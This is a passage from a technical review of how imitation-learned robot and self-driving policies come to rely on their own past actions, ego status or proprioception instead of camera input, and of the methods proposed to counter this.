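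Lee then swapped single inputs between recorded frames. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the image or the goal changed it by 0.01, although the expert's commands in two frames typically differed by 1.13. This test gives much stronger evidence of a self-referential shortcut than a predictability ratio does, because it changes one input at a time.

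When Lee withheld the last command from the policy, it relied on its measured velocity instead. DAgger produced the first successful missions, but none of the six resulting policies completed more than 21.1% of its missions without an added safety system. These policies also still copied the last action on expert frames.

Lee's result is evidence against the simple rule that regression policies copy their past actions and diffusion policies don't. In Lee's case the last command was a direct input, and on the expert's flights it was within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one. Torne and colleagues also gave diffusion policies their last 16 actions directly. Without past-token prediction, those policies still performed poorly, but the paper reports only success rates for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether they were copying.

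### The coverage argument

Parts of a history other than the previous action can also mislead a policy. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) blame a more general problem: demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can produce. If each of ten grasps can succeed or fail, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Human demonstrators mostly succeed, so their recordings contain few of the sequences that a policy that fails more often will produce.

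One of their simulated tasks is to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change between runs. The policy has to remember how many buttons it has pressed, because after a 1 the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3. To test whether the policy represented its progress, they trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's internal features.

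In this task, policies did better when they predicted longer chunks of actions. For policies that predicted 10 actions at a time, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high on their own rollouts as on expert recordings. For policies that predicted 50, it was 2.9 times as high, and they entered more of the password correctly. Policies trained with chunks of 50 still beat those trained with chunks of 10 when they carried out only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit did not come only from acting for longer without a new prediction. Sobol Mark and colleagues think that predicting further ahead leads the network to learn more reliable features.

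They then tried to correct this by training the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed. The encoder became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but its accuracy on the policy's own rollouts fell from 86% to 18%, close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing among the seven possible counts. The share of digits entered correctly fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, and that no extra training objective can make up for relevant histories missing from the recordings. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to track its progress in a way that works only on expert histories. But it tested only one extra objective on one task, and another, past-token prediction, helped on some of their other tasks. Their argument is similar to Spencer and colleagues' covariate-shift account, but applies to whole histories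 instead of single situations.

If coverage is the problem, more demonstrations should help, and they eventually did in one real-robot task, swapping two mugs at a coffee machine. The researchers recorded up to 900 demonstrations. The first additions made a policy with plain history worse, perhaps because the added demonstrations were more varied, but with enough of them the policy matched the researchers' own method.

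More demonstrations of the same kind may not be enough in other settings. When Park and Levine trained policies on a continuous stream of new simulated demonstrations, including history could still lower the training loss while hurting performance. Either copying or the larger range of possible inputs could explain this. In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave policies a simple navigation task in which the goal was visible only once. The policies succeeded less often as the required history grew longer, and adding more demonstrations seemed to help less and less.

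Another way to widen coverage is to record the policy's own attempts. *MEM* (2026), a system that gives a large robot model up to 54 seconds of visual memory, is trained on such recordings alongside human demonstrations.

### Keeping only the key moments

Sobol Mark and colleagues instead reduce the number of different histories the policy can receive. Their method, Big Picture Policies, gives the policy the current observation and a few keyframes, which are past frames that show an important event. For example, a robot that has to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl needs to know how many handfuls it has already dropped there, but not how many times it missed.

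A separate vision-language model picks the keyframes. About once a second, it receives the current and previous camera images and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. If it answers "yes" several times in a row, the system keeps only the first of those frames. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so during training the policy never receives keyframes from the last three seconds.

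Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. The puzzle scores are the average share of the task completed, and the other figures are success rates.

| Task | Current observation only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
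| Swap mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

These tests were small. In the drawer search, each policy had 18 attempts, and the keyframe policy succeeded in six. In the puzzle, the keyframe policy and the past-token prediction policy each completed the whole task in only two of 18 attempts.

The failures with plain history looked like replayed demonstrations. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. It was following the usual sequence of movements instead of responding to what was in its gripper.

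Past-token prediction helped when past movements showed how far the task had progressed, as in the puzzle, but not when the same movement could follow either success or failure. For example, a robot pulls its hand away from the marshmallows the same way whether or not it has picked any up, so the policy can predict that movement without knowing whether the robot succeeded.

This is also a reason for caution about *ActMem-VLA* (2026), which deliberately gives a robot its past actions, but not its past images, as a signal of progress. A record of movements alone doesn't show whether a grasp worked, although the current image may.

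The keyframe method depends on an accurate and fast enough vision-language model. In the marshmallow task, the model sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a success, and the robot then marked the task as finished too early. For the mugs, choosing keyframes perfectly raised success from 60% to 70%. Dashora and colleagues avoid the delay by using vision-language models only during training, to teach a small network which parts of past images to remember. In their tests, this learned memory outperformed a policy that received selected keyframes while it ran.

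### Which findings conflict

The adversary and past-token prediction have opposite effects on a policy, but their results are compatible because the policies differed. Wen and colleagues used the adversary on regression policies that were more predictable than the expert, while Torne and colleagues used past-token prediction on diffusion policies that were less predictable. Neither group tested the other's method on the policies where its own worked best.

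The studies of diffusion policies disagree more directly. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different network designs, history lengths and amounts of data. Plain history worked well on many tasks when the policy had a suitable network and enough demonstrations. The diffusion transformer, the type of network Torne and colleagues used, often failed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this could explain why earlier work found plain history so harmful.

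They also had a robot do the marshmallow task with a plain history of 92 observations. It succeeded at a high rate after 100 demonstrations, whereas Sobol Mark and colleagues had used 250 and found that keyframes were needed. The two groups used different robots and set-ups, which may explain the difference.

The benefit of past-token prediction is also in doubt. Torne and colleagues trained the image encoder on short histories and then froze it, mainly to save computation, and attributed the better results to predicting past actions. Agarwal and colleagues separated the effects of prediction and freezing, and found that predicting past actions had no clear benefit on its own, while freezing the encoder contributed to success on most tasks. But when Sobol Mark and colleagues froze the encoder, their password score fell from 55.5% to 43.5%. All these results are for diffusion policies, so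 the type of policy can't explain the conflict, although the tasks and network designs differed.

Researchers also disagree about why action chunks help. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that chunks improve the network's features. In many of their tests, a policy that predicted one action at a time from an older observation did as well as one that used chunks. But they studied policies without a long history, so chunks could still improve features when a policy has a history full of misleading patterns.

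Agarwal and colleagues found that more data narrowed the gap between policies with long and short histories. With little data, longer histories lowered both held-out loss and success in one task, the same pattern that Wen and colleagues describe, although each setting had only one training run. In another task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and then back to where it started. When policies with long histories managed the pushing, they usually chose the correct side, so most of their failures came from handling the block rather than from memory. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether those policies were copying their past actions, and they say the role of causal confusion in diffusion policies still needs rigorous study.

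## Cars that plan from their own speed instead of the road

Much research on self-driving cars concerns planners, policies that output the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. A planner usually receives ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and recent path. This input is useful, but it can let a planner score highly while making little use of its cameras.

### Early warnings

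In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each network received the view from the car and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the drawing also included a trail of the car's own past positions. The trail lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts held-out expert actions, from 0.989 to 0.834. But the average distance the car drove before the game had to take over also fell, from 268.95 to 144.92.

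de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving, while Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data. Adding a coarse road map instead of the trail also shortened the distance, but only to 218.94. Extra input may therefore do some harm whatever it contains, but the trail did far more.

A driving policy may learn a harmful shortcut from its speed reading alone. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem", in which a car that has stopped fails to start again. In recordings, a stationary car, for instance at a red light, is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so a cloned policy can learn to apply no throttle at low speed.

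They trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program. With more training data, a larger share of runs failed because the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. This doesn't necessarily contradict Spencer and colleagues, who expect more demonstrations to help if the recordings cover the situations that matter. All the recordings here came from one simulated town, so the extra hours mostly added similar situations.

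To address this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would pick up visual cues such as free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate barely changed, from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

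Engineers at Waymo instead hid the misleading input in some training examples. Their planner received an overhead picture with a trail of the car's past positions. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, warn that such a planner may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. It would then fail to stop when driving on its own, because nothing would make it start slowing. They therefore erased everything in the trail except the current position in half the training examples. They also trained on artificially disturbed paths and penalised collisions, and the resulting system drove a real car.

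### A planner without cameras

The best-known case involves nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. A planner receives the recording up to some moment and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. It is scored on L2 error, the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions, and on collision rate, how often the predicted path would have hit another road user. Both scores are open-loop because the car never follows the predicted path.

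In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network called AD-MLP that used no camera or laser scanner data. Its input was 21 numbers: twelve for the car's last four positions and headings, six for its velocity and acceleration, and three for a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 m, about 20% less than the 0.37 m of VAD-Base, the most accurate camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819.

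Most of AD-MLP's accuracy came from ego status. The error was 0.97 m with the past path alone, 0.49 m with acceleration added, and 0.35 m with velocity as well. Adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m, partly because the command leaked information about the correct path. It was set to "left" or "right" if the recorded driver moved more than two metres to that side over the next three seconds. But VAD-Base also received a command and ego status, so these inputs don't explain why it did no better than AD-MLP. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an "impractical toy" that could not drive on real roads.

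In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment without the past path, because a human driver had produced it and other planners didn't use it. Their version still had an error of 0.35 m, against 0.37 m for VAD-Base, a well-known camera-based planner. Even a rule that continued straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 m. When Li and colleagues removed ego status from VAD-Base and UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner, VAD-Base had an error of 1.25 m and UniAD had an error of 1.03 m.

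### How an average hides the fault

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually good enough. Suppose a planner that relies on ego status has an error of 0.3 m on 74 straight clips and 1.5 m on 26 others. Its mean error is (74 × 0.3 + 26 × 1.5) / 100 = 0.61 m, which doesn't show that its error is five times as large when the driver has to respond to something.

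A second planner with errors of 0.54 m on the straight clips and 0.8 m on the harder ones would have the same mean. The benchmark would rank the two planners equally, even though the second would be almost twice as accurate on the harder clips. Cutting the error by 0.1 m on the straight clips also lowers the mean by 0.074 m, while the same cut on the harder clips, where improvement matters more, lowers it by only 0.026 m.

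Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a simple camera-based planner without ego status to recognise the road layout as well. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Because turns make up only about 13% of the test data, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, which made the change look harmful.

Li and colleagues also measured how often the predicted path crossed the edge of the road, which can show some differences that the average hides. The rate was 8.62% for the rule that always continues straight, 2.93% for their camera-free network, 2.47% for VAD-Base and 1.59% for UniAD with ego status. By this measure, the two camera-based planners did better than the network without cameras.

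### Blank images and false speeds

A blind baseline such as AD-MLP shows that a planner can pass the benchmark without using any information about the road, but this doesn't establish that VAD-Base or any other particular planner ignores the road, because a different network may reach the same score in a different way.

To find out which inputs a planner uses, researchers have to change them. Li and colleagues altered either the camera images or the speed reading given to the trained VAD-Base planner and left the other inputs unchanged.

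| Change to the input | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Snow added to the images | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| All images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD-Base detected no objects, yet its average error rose by only 0.09 m. The images still had some effect, since collisions and road-edge crossings both rose by at least half. Most clips show straight driving, so blanking the images could change the average error only slightly even if the planner uses its cameras in the few clips where they matter.

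The false speeds had a much larger effect, but that alone doesn't prove a self-referential shortcut. A shorter path would be right if the car really were moving at half the speed, but it still counts as an error here because L2 compares the plan with the path driven at the true speed. Halving the speed and multiplying it by 1.5 each produced about half the error of setting it to zero, as expected if the length of the planned path scaled with the speed reading. The result does show that the images did little to correct a false reading.

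Li and colleagues also found signs that ego status affects what a network learns. Their own planner trained much faster with ego status, but its internal map of the surroundings was most active close to the car and often behind it. Without ego status, the activity was mostly ahead of the car. They suggest that ego status left the network with little need to learn from the images.

### Harder benchmarks

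AD-MLP does badly on tests with more varied driving. It had a 1% success rate in closed-loop driving on *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator. It also had the highest open-loop error of the planners tested there, so open-loop scores can identify a blind planner if the clips are difficult enough.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out clips that a car could solve by holding a constant speed, and scores each planned path for safety and progress in a four-second simulation. A network that uses only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100 on the benchmark's first version. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much a planner could gain from knowing the place but not the current traffic. They replaced a planner's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same location and retrained it. The retrained planner scored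 91.1, against 93.7 for the original.

Part of the explanation is that the recorded ego status in this realistic benchmark reveals what the human driver had already begun to do, as in the brake-light problem. Löwens and colleagues examined cases in which the planner stopped at a red light or crosswalk, and in most of them the car was already braking at the start. The planner only had to keep braking, and its stored information about the crosswalk helped it do so.

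The planner without cameras lost its advantage when its own choices determined the car's path. On 14 scenes in the RealEngine simulator, it scored 87.1 in open-loop tests, slightly above the 86.6 of the planner with cameras. In closed-loop tests, it scored 72.3 against 88.2. After the first step of those tests, its ego status came from its own driving instead of the human driver's.

On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes, every route starts with the car standing still, so the planner can't use the initial ego status as a shortcut. The success rate was 30.5% with cameras, 9.5% with stored information and 2.4% with neither. Long routes don't guarantee a demanding test, however. On a third closed-loop benchmark, some runs lasted up to 56 seconds, but most routes were straight, and the planner scored 32.2 without cameras and 36.4 with them.

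Another test keeps the car's history the same and changes its destination. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a closed-loop benchmark from Waymo recordings to detect planners that merely extend their past motion, a form of the copycat problem. For the same one second of history, they added destinations that required the car to turn, change lanes or go straight. A planner trained by behavior cloning reached its destination in 51% of the original scenarios but only 20.5% of the enlarged set.

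That drop overstates the copying, because the planner didn't receive the destination, so it couldn't know which way to turn. When the researchers always chose the one of its six candidate paths that ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 30.8% of cases. A version with added reinforcement learning, which did receive the destination, succeeded in 49.6%. But its collision rate rose from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the rate at which it left the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%.

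### Newer models

Reliance on ego status also appears in planners built on large vision-language models, and it seems to affect speed more than steering. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) used 120 clips to test a driving model that writes out its reasoning. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned speed profile roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For steering, the cameras mattered much more.

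Some of this gap is unavoidable, because any plan for a car's speed has to start from its current speed. But the ratio was still about 12 in another 120 clips of work zones, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual events. In those clips, the camera images should have more influence on whether the car slows down.

*Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models a false figure for the car's own speed. Their scores on questions about current and future speed fell below random guessing, so they were relying on the figure without reliably checking it against the images. Repeating a supplied speed may be reasonable when the question is about the car itself, but that speed is a poor guide to how fast another vehicle is moving. Yet when the models estimated another vehicle's speed, their answers correlated more strongly with the car's own speed than with the other vehicle's.

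Video models that predict what a car's camera will show if the car follows a given plan allow a cleaner test. *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) kept the plan fixed and replayed the preceding video at half speed or one and a half times the speed. This should not change the prediction for stationary scenery, but the length of the camera path predicted by one model, DrivingWorld, changed by about a third. The altered history did not affect another model, Epona, so not all such models have this fault.

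### Separating the inputs or changing the training

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, blame the network's design as well as the data. Many planners combine ego status with the camera features early, which makes it easy for the network to plan without interpreting the scene. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches, one that processes the scene without ego status in its image encoder and one that uses ego status. A final module combines their proposals.

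On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an average error of 0.47 m, against 0.61 m for the researchers' own run of VAD. In turns, the errors were 0.63 m and 0.91 m. Setting the speed reading to zero raised AdaptiveAD's error to 4.08 m and VAD's to 5.54 m. AdaptiveAD was still more accurate, but both errors grew by similar factors, about 8.7 and 9.1. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the same change cut AdaptiveAD's success rate from 19.2% to 5.8%.

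Separating the branches, with no other change, raised the average error from 0.57 m to 0.62 m, although collisions fell. Tang and colleagues attribute the larger error to motion blur, because the scene branch could no longer use ego status to correct for the car's own movement between images. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by training that branch to imitate features from the branch that had ego status.

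The training method may matter more than restricting the planner's inputs. *DriveMLP* (2026) trained the same small network by behavioural cloning and by reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, each with and without ego status. Ego status lowered the cloned planner's driving score slightly, from 54.90 to 53.64, and lowered a larger cloned network's score more, from 61.25 to 54.76. It raised the score of the planner trained by reinforcement learning from 78.79 to 90.38. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a car's history, though harmful in their cloned policies, would be very useful to planners trained by reinforcement learning.

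## Robot arms that follow the gripper's position instead of the object

A robot arm's policy can make much the same mistake as a planner that relies on its speed reading. Most arm policies receive proprioception, which includes the gripper's position, as well as camera images. In the demonstrations, the gripper's position often predicts the next movement well, so a policy can learn to follow the gripper's usual path and make little use of the images.

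### A pen, a holder and three table heights

Zhao and colleagues, who argue for removing proprioception, fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. People recorded 300 demonstrations by remote control, about five hours in all. The table was always 80 cm high and the holder was always in the same place. The policy's output was relative, specifying how far to move the gripper from its current position rather than a target position.

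At a table height of 80 cm, the policy succeeded in all 30 trials. At 72 cm and at 90 cm, it failed in all 30. The researchers then tried three changes to the height reading or to the whole proprioceptive input:

| Change | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Reported gripper height shifted by the table's change | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Random noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
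| Proprioception removed | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |

The shifted reading is the most informative of these tests because it changes only the gripper height reported to the policy. Suppose the table is at 90 cm and the gripper is 12 cm above it. The true gripper height is 102 cm, but the researchers report 92 cm, the reading the policy would have received at the original table. The images and the trained network stay the same, and so does the right movement, because the pen is still 12 cm below the gripper. Success rose from 0 to 30 out of 30. The images must therefore have been good enough for the task, and the height reading alone caused the failure.

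This meets the defining test for a self-referential shortcut because the policy's movement depended on the gripper's height above the floor, while the correct relative movement did not. The policy failed when given an accurate height reading and succeeded when given a false one. Adding noise to this input or removing it means training a new network, which may also learn different things from the images, so those results are harder to trace to a single cause.

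The test does not show which wrong rule the policy had learned. The policy may have steered towards the heights in the demonstrations, or an unfamiliar pairing of image and proprioceptive reading may have produced useless movements. More varied demonstrations did not fix the problem. Zhao and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations at each of ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, but a policy that used proprioception still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm.

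### Relative movements and a wide enough view

Removing proprioception helps only if the policy can choose the right output without it. When the gripper is 12 cm above the pen, the command "move down 12 cm" works at any table height, but "move to a height of 80 cm" works only at the original table and would drive the gripper into a 90 cm table. The images look the same at both tables, so a policy without proprioception cannot determine which height to output.

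Relative changes to the arm's joint angles have a similar problem, because their effect depends on the arm's current pose. If an arm has a single 50 cm link, turning it down by 10 degrees from horizontal lowers the hand by 8.7 cm, but the same turn from 45 degrees below horizontal lowers it by only 5.6 cm. Zhao and colleagues tried absolute gripper positions, absolute joint angles and relative joint angles without proprioception. Policies using each of these succeeded in every trial at the original positions and failed in every trial at new ones.

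The policy also has to find the pen and the holder in its images. An ordinary wrist camera, with an 87-by-58-degree field of view, sometimes misses them. The researchers therefore mounted two wide-angle cameras, each covering 120 by 120 degrees, above and below the gripper. They changed both the input and the cameras, so the effects of the two changes need to be separated. In the sideways test below, they moved the holder by 5 or 10 cm.

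| Set-up | New table heights | Holder moved sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Proprioception kept, wide-angle cameras | 0% | 0% |
| Proprioception removed, ordinary wrist camera | 87% | 27% |
| Proprioception removed, wide-angle cameras | 98% | 58% |

Better cameras did not help a policy that kept its proprioception. Removing proprioception brought most of the gain for changes in table height, while the cameras accounted for about half of the gain for sideways shifts. The exact split is uncertain, because the trials reported in the first table come to 78%, not 87%, for what appears to be the same set-up. Two harder tasks give a cleaner comparison, because they used ordinary cameras throughout. Removing proprioception raised success at folding a shirt from 18% to 83% when the researchers moved the arms sideways, and raised success at fetching a bottle from a refrigerator from 12% to 78% when they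 moved the refrigerator.

Part of the problem comes from the frame of reference rather than from proprioception itself. The overhead camera is fixed to the room, so its view changes when the table height changes, whereas a wrist camera moves with the gripper. Without the overhead camera, the policy succeeded in every trial at the new heights and the new holder positions. With the table at 100 cm, success rose from 0% to 100%. The overhead image, like the height reading, had made the policy depend on the locations in the demonstrations, even though most of that image shows things other than the robot's own state.

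Removing proprioception also has drawbacks. The policies sometimes needed more training when the robot moved to a room with a different background, and the idle arm on two-armed robots occasionally moved unexpectedly.

### Why the gripper's position predicts the object's

In the pen task, the holder never moved during training, so the gripper's position was informative. The correlation also arises when objects move, because people steer the gripper towards them. Halfway through a reach, the gripper's position indicates roughly where the object is.

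Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, measured how much policies rely on this. The policies received a noisy measurement of the object's position instead of images, along with the gripper's pose. They learned two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and moving a can, from 200 human demonstrations each. Let s² be the variance of the noise, and let V be the variance of the error the policy makes when it infers the object's position from its own state. The policy's sensitivity to the measurement, as a share of the sensitivity of a policy trained without noise, should then be

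α = V / (V + s²)

In the nut task, the noise had a standard deviation of 12 mm, and the policies acted as if their own pose located the nut to within about 6.5 mm. This gives α = 42 / (42 + 144) = 0.23, so a change in the measured position had less than a quarter of its normal effect. Doubling the standard deviation would lower α to 0.07. Malili estimated V once for each type of policy and task, and the formula then predicted ten new sensitivities with an average error of 0.025.

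In recordings, the gripper's pose adds information that the noisy measurement of the object's position lacks, because the person controlling the robot saw where the object really was. In a rollout, the pose reflects only where the policy has already moved the gripper. If the measurement is always off in the same direction, each movement towards the wrong place makes the gripper's pose agree more closely with the wrong measurement.

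Malili tested this by adding a constant offset to the measured position during rollouts. In all 15 policies that passed the preliminary checks, the gripper's aim shifted by more than α times the offset. For diffusion policies moving the can, α was 0.25, but the aim shifted by about 85% of the offset. The gripper's pose therefore offered little protection against a persistent error. Policies with a lower α also succeeded less often, although the amount of training noise predicted success equally well.

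Malili distinguishes this from causal confusion, because the link between pose and object is real in the demonstrations and the policy weights that link roughly by its accuracy. It is closer to causal delusion, because the policy treats its own movements as evidence about the object's hidden position. These experiments used coordinates and artificial noise, so they show how the correlation can mislead a policy but do not measure what happened inside π0.

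### Why training favours the body signal

Lu, Xia and colleagues argue in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that training prevents the image part of the network from learning enough, although a policy with good images could in principle ignore the gripper's position. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change, but the proprioceptive reading of how far it is open changes directly. The network can therefore reduce its training error faster by using proprioception than by using the images.

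Their argument concerns the gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the network. In a simplified form, the predicted action â is the sum of a contribution from proprioception and one from the images. The loss is (â − a)², where a is the expert's action. By the chain rule, the gradient for the image part is

2(â − a) × (effect of the image features on â) × (effect of the image weights on those features)

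The first factor is the error of the whole prediction. Suppose the right action is 1 and the image part, which has learned nothing, contributes 0. If proprioception also contributes 0, the first factor is 2(0 − 1) = −2. If proprioception already contributes 0.9, the factor is 2(0.9 − 1) = −0.2, and the image part learns a tenth as much from that example. The image part stays weak even though it would be more useful once the object moves.

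To find when this matters, the researchers swapped policies during a run. In a simulated assembly task, the arm had to pick up a part and fit it onto a base. A policy that used only images controlled the arm except for ten consecutive time steps, when a policy that also had proprioception took over. The swap made little difference while the arm continued a movement, such as moving forward. It noticeably lowered the success rate when the motion had to change, such as when the arm was locating the base or fitting the part onto it.

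This fits the explanation, because a policy needs little information beyond the current motion to continue a movement, but needs to know where the object is to start the next one. However, the swap replaces the whole policy, not just its proprioceptive reading, so it cannot show that the second policy was following its own state at those moments. The second policy also took over in situations the other policy had produced, which might put it at a disadvantage.

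Some separate evidence suggests that the image part learned too little. Lu and colleagues took the image part of a policy trained with both inputs, froze it, and trained a new output network on its features. The resulting policy succeeded in 61% of assembly runs, compared with 83% for a policy trained on images alone from the start.

The paper also states that proprioception contains no information about the object. That is true at the start of a run, because the gripper always starts in the same place and the object does not. Malili's results suggest that proprioception does contain information about the object halfway through a demonstration, which may be another reason the network relies on proprioception so early in training.

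### Slowing down the body signal

Lu and colleagues propose keeping proprioception but slowing how quickly the policy learns from it when the motion is changing. Their method divides each demonstration into stretches in which the gripper keeps moving, turning or closing in the same way. A small network then estimates ρ, the probability that a time step belongs to a transition between stretches. During training, the method multiplies the gradient for the policy's proprioceptive part by (1 − ρ) and leaves the image part's gradient unchanged.

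Suppose an ordinary training step would change a proprioceptive weight by 0.010. The method multiplies that change by 1 − ρ and by a constant λ, which the researchers set to 0.3. During a steady reach, with ρ = 0.1, the weight changes by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.0027. When the arm has to find the base, with ρ = 0.9, it changes by only 0.0003. The researchers applied the method only in the first 50 of 100 passes through the data.

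The resulting policies did better than those trained on images alone, while simply adding proprioception made policies worse:

| Tests | Images only | Images and proprioception | Both, with gradient adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight simulated tasks | 72.6% | 62.8% | 80.7% |
| Six real-robot tasks, 120 runs in all | 63.3% | 43.3% | 82.5% |
| Octo, a pretrained robot model, on four simulated tasks | 83.3% | 73.0% | 90.0% |

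In threading, where the arm has to push a pin through a hole, the policy succeeded 44% of the time with images only, 33% with images and proprioception, and 53% with the adjustment. The gain over images only suggests that proprioception is useful once the image part has learned enough. The adjustment also helped when objects started outside the area covered by the demonstrations. From such starting positions, the three policies scored 59%, 32% and 67% at moving a cube between bins.

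The timing of the adjustment may not explain all of this. Because λ is 0.3, the method slows the proprioceptive part to less than a third of its normal rate even during steady movement. The published algorithm also averages ρ over each batch of training examples, so the adjustment is coarser than a separate one for each time step. But success in the assembly task fell from about 95% to 83% when people, rather than the algorithm, marked the transitions, so the choice of moments seems to matter.

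Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.4 worked well, but 0.1 and 0.8 gave 77% and 70% in the assembly task, close to the 75% without any adjustment. The paper attributes the poor result at 0.1 to too little slowing, although in its formula a smaller λ means more slowing.

### False completion

A policy that follows its own state can also carry on with a task that has gone wrong. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use "false completion" for cases where a robot behaves as if it has finished although the cameras show that the goal is unmet. The models they study have no signal for completion, so the researchers count a policy as finished when its actions stop changing much.

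To provoke the fault, researchers had π0 move a cup on a real robot and made the gripper close before it held the cup. The gripper's state then resembled a successful grasp, but the images showed the cup still standing on the table. The robot went on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials and returned to the cup in the other four. When the researchers set the proprioceptive input to zero, it returned to the cup in 33 of 50.

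Changing only that input reversed the usual behaviour, which is strong evidence of a self-referential shortcut. Proprioception doesn't explain every failure, since a third of the runs still went on to the goal without it. The wrist camera also shows whether the gripper is closed, so the policy could have picked up the same misleading cue from the images.

Zeroing the proprioceptive input also lowered success in normal runs from 70% to 40%. Li and colleagues conclude that proprioception provides information that vision can't replace. But the description suggests that they zeroed the input of a finished model without retraining it, so the arm may have failed simply because the input was unfamiliar. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, zeroing lowered π0's average success from 94.2% to 90.5%. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained π0 without proprioception, it scored 94.5% on the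 same tasks, compared with 93.8% when trained with it.

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks. In five of them, the simulator opens the gripper after it has held an object for a set time, dropping the object. In the other three, the target has changed places with a similar object, or both the target and its destination have moved. π0 succeeded in 36% of runs. Their own system, ReViP, succeeded in 59%, or 62% with a larger vision-language model.

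ReViP keeps proprioception and tries to increase the influence of the images. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene once per action chunk and describes the state of the task, for example that the robot is not holding the cream cheese. The system converts this description into numbers that strengthen or weaken the policy's visual and language features. The improvement may come from this extra description of the scene rather than from a better balance between the inputs. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because it measures only whether the robot succeeds. A robot that notices a dropped bottle but fails to pick it up gets the same score as one that never notices it.

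### Drop, re-encode or rebalance

Researchers disagree about what to do with proprioception partly because it has helped some policies and harmed others. Lu and colleagues report that the pretrained policy HPT clearly improved when it used proprioception together with vision, but Octo's developers found that policies given proprioception generally did worse. The Octo team suspected causal confusion, a diagnosis that is disputed both here and in other cases, while another group blamed overfitting.

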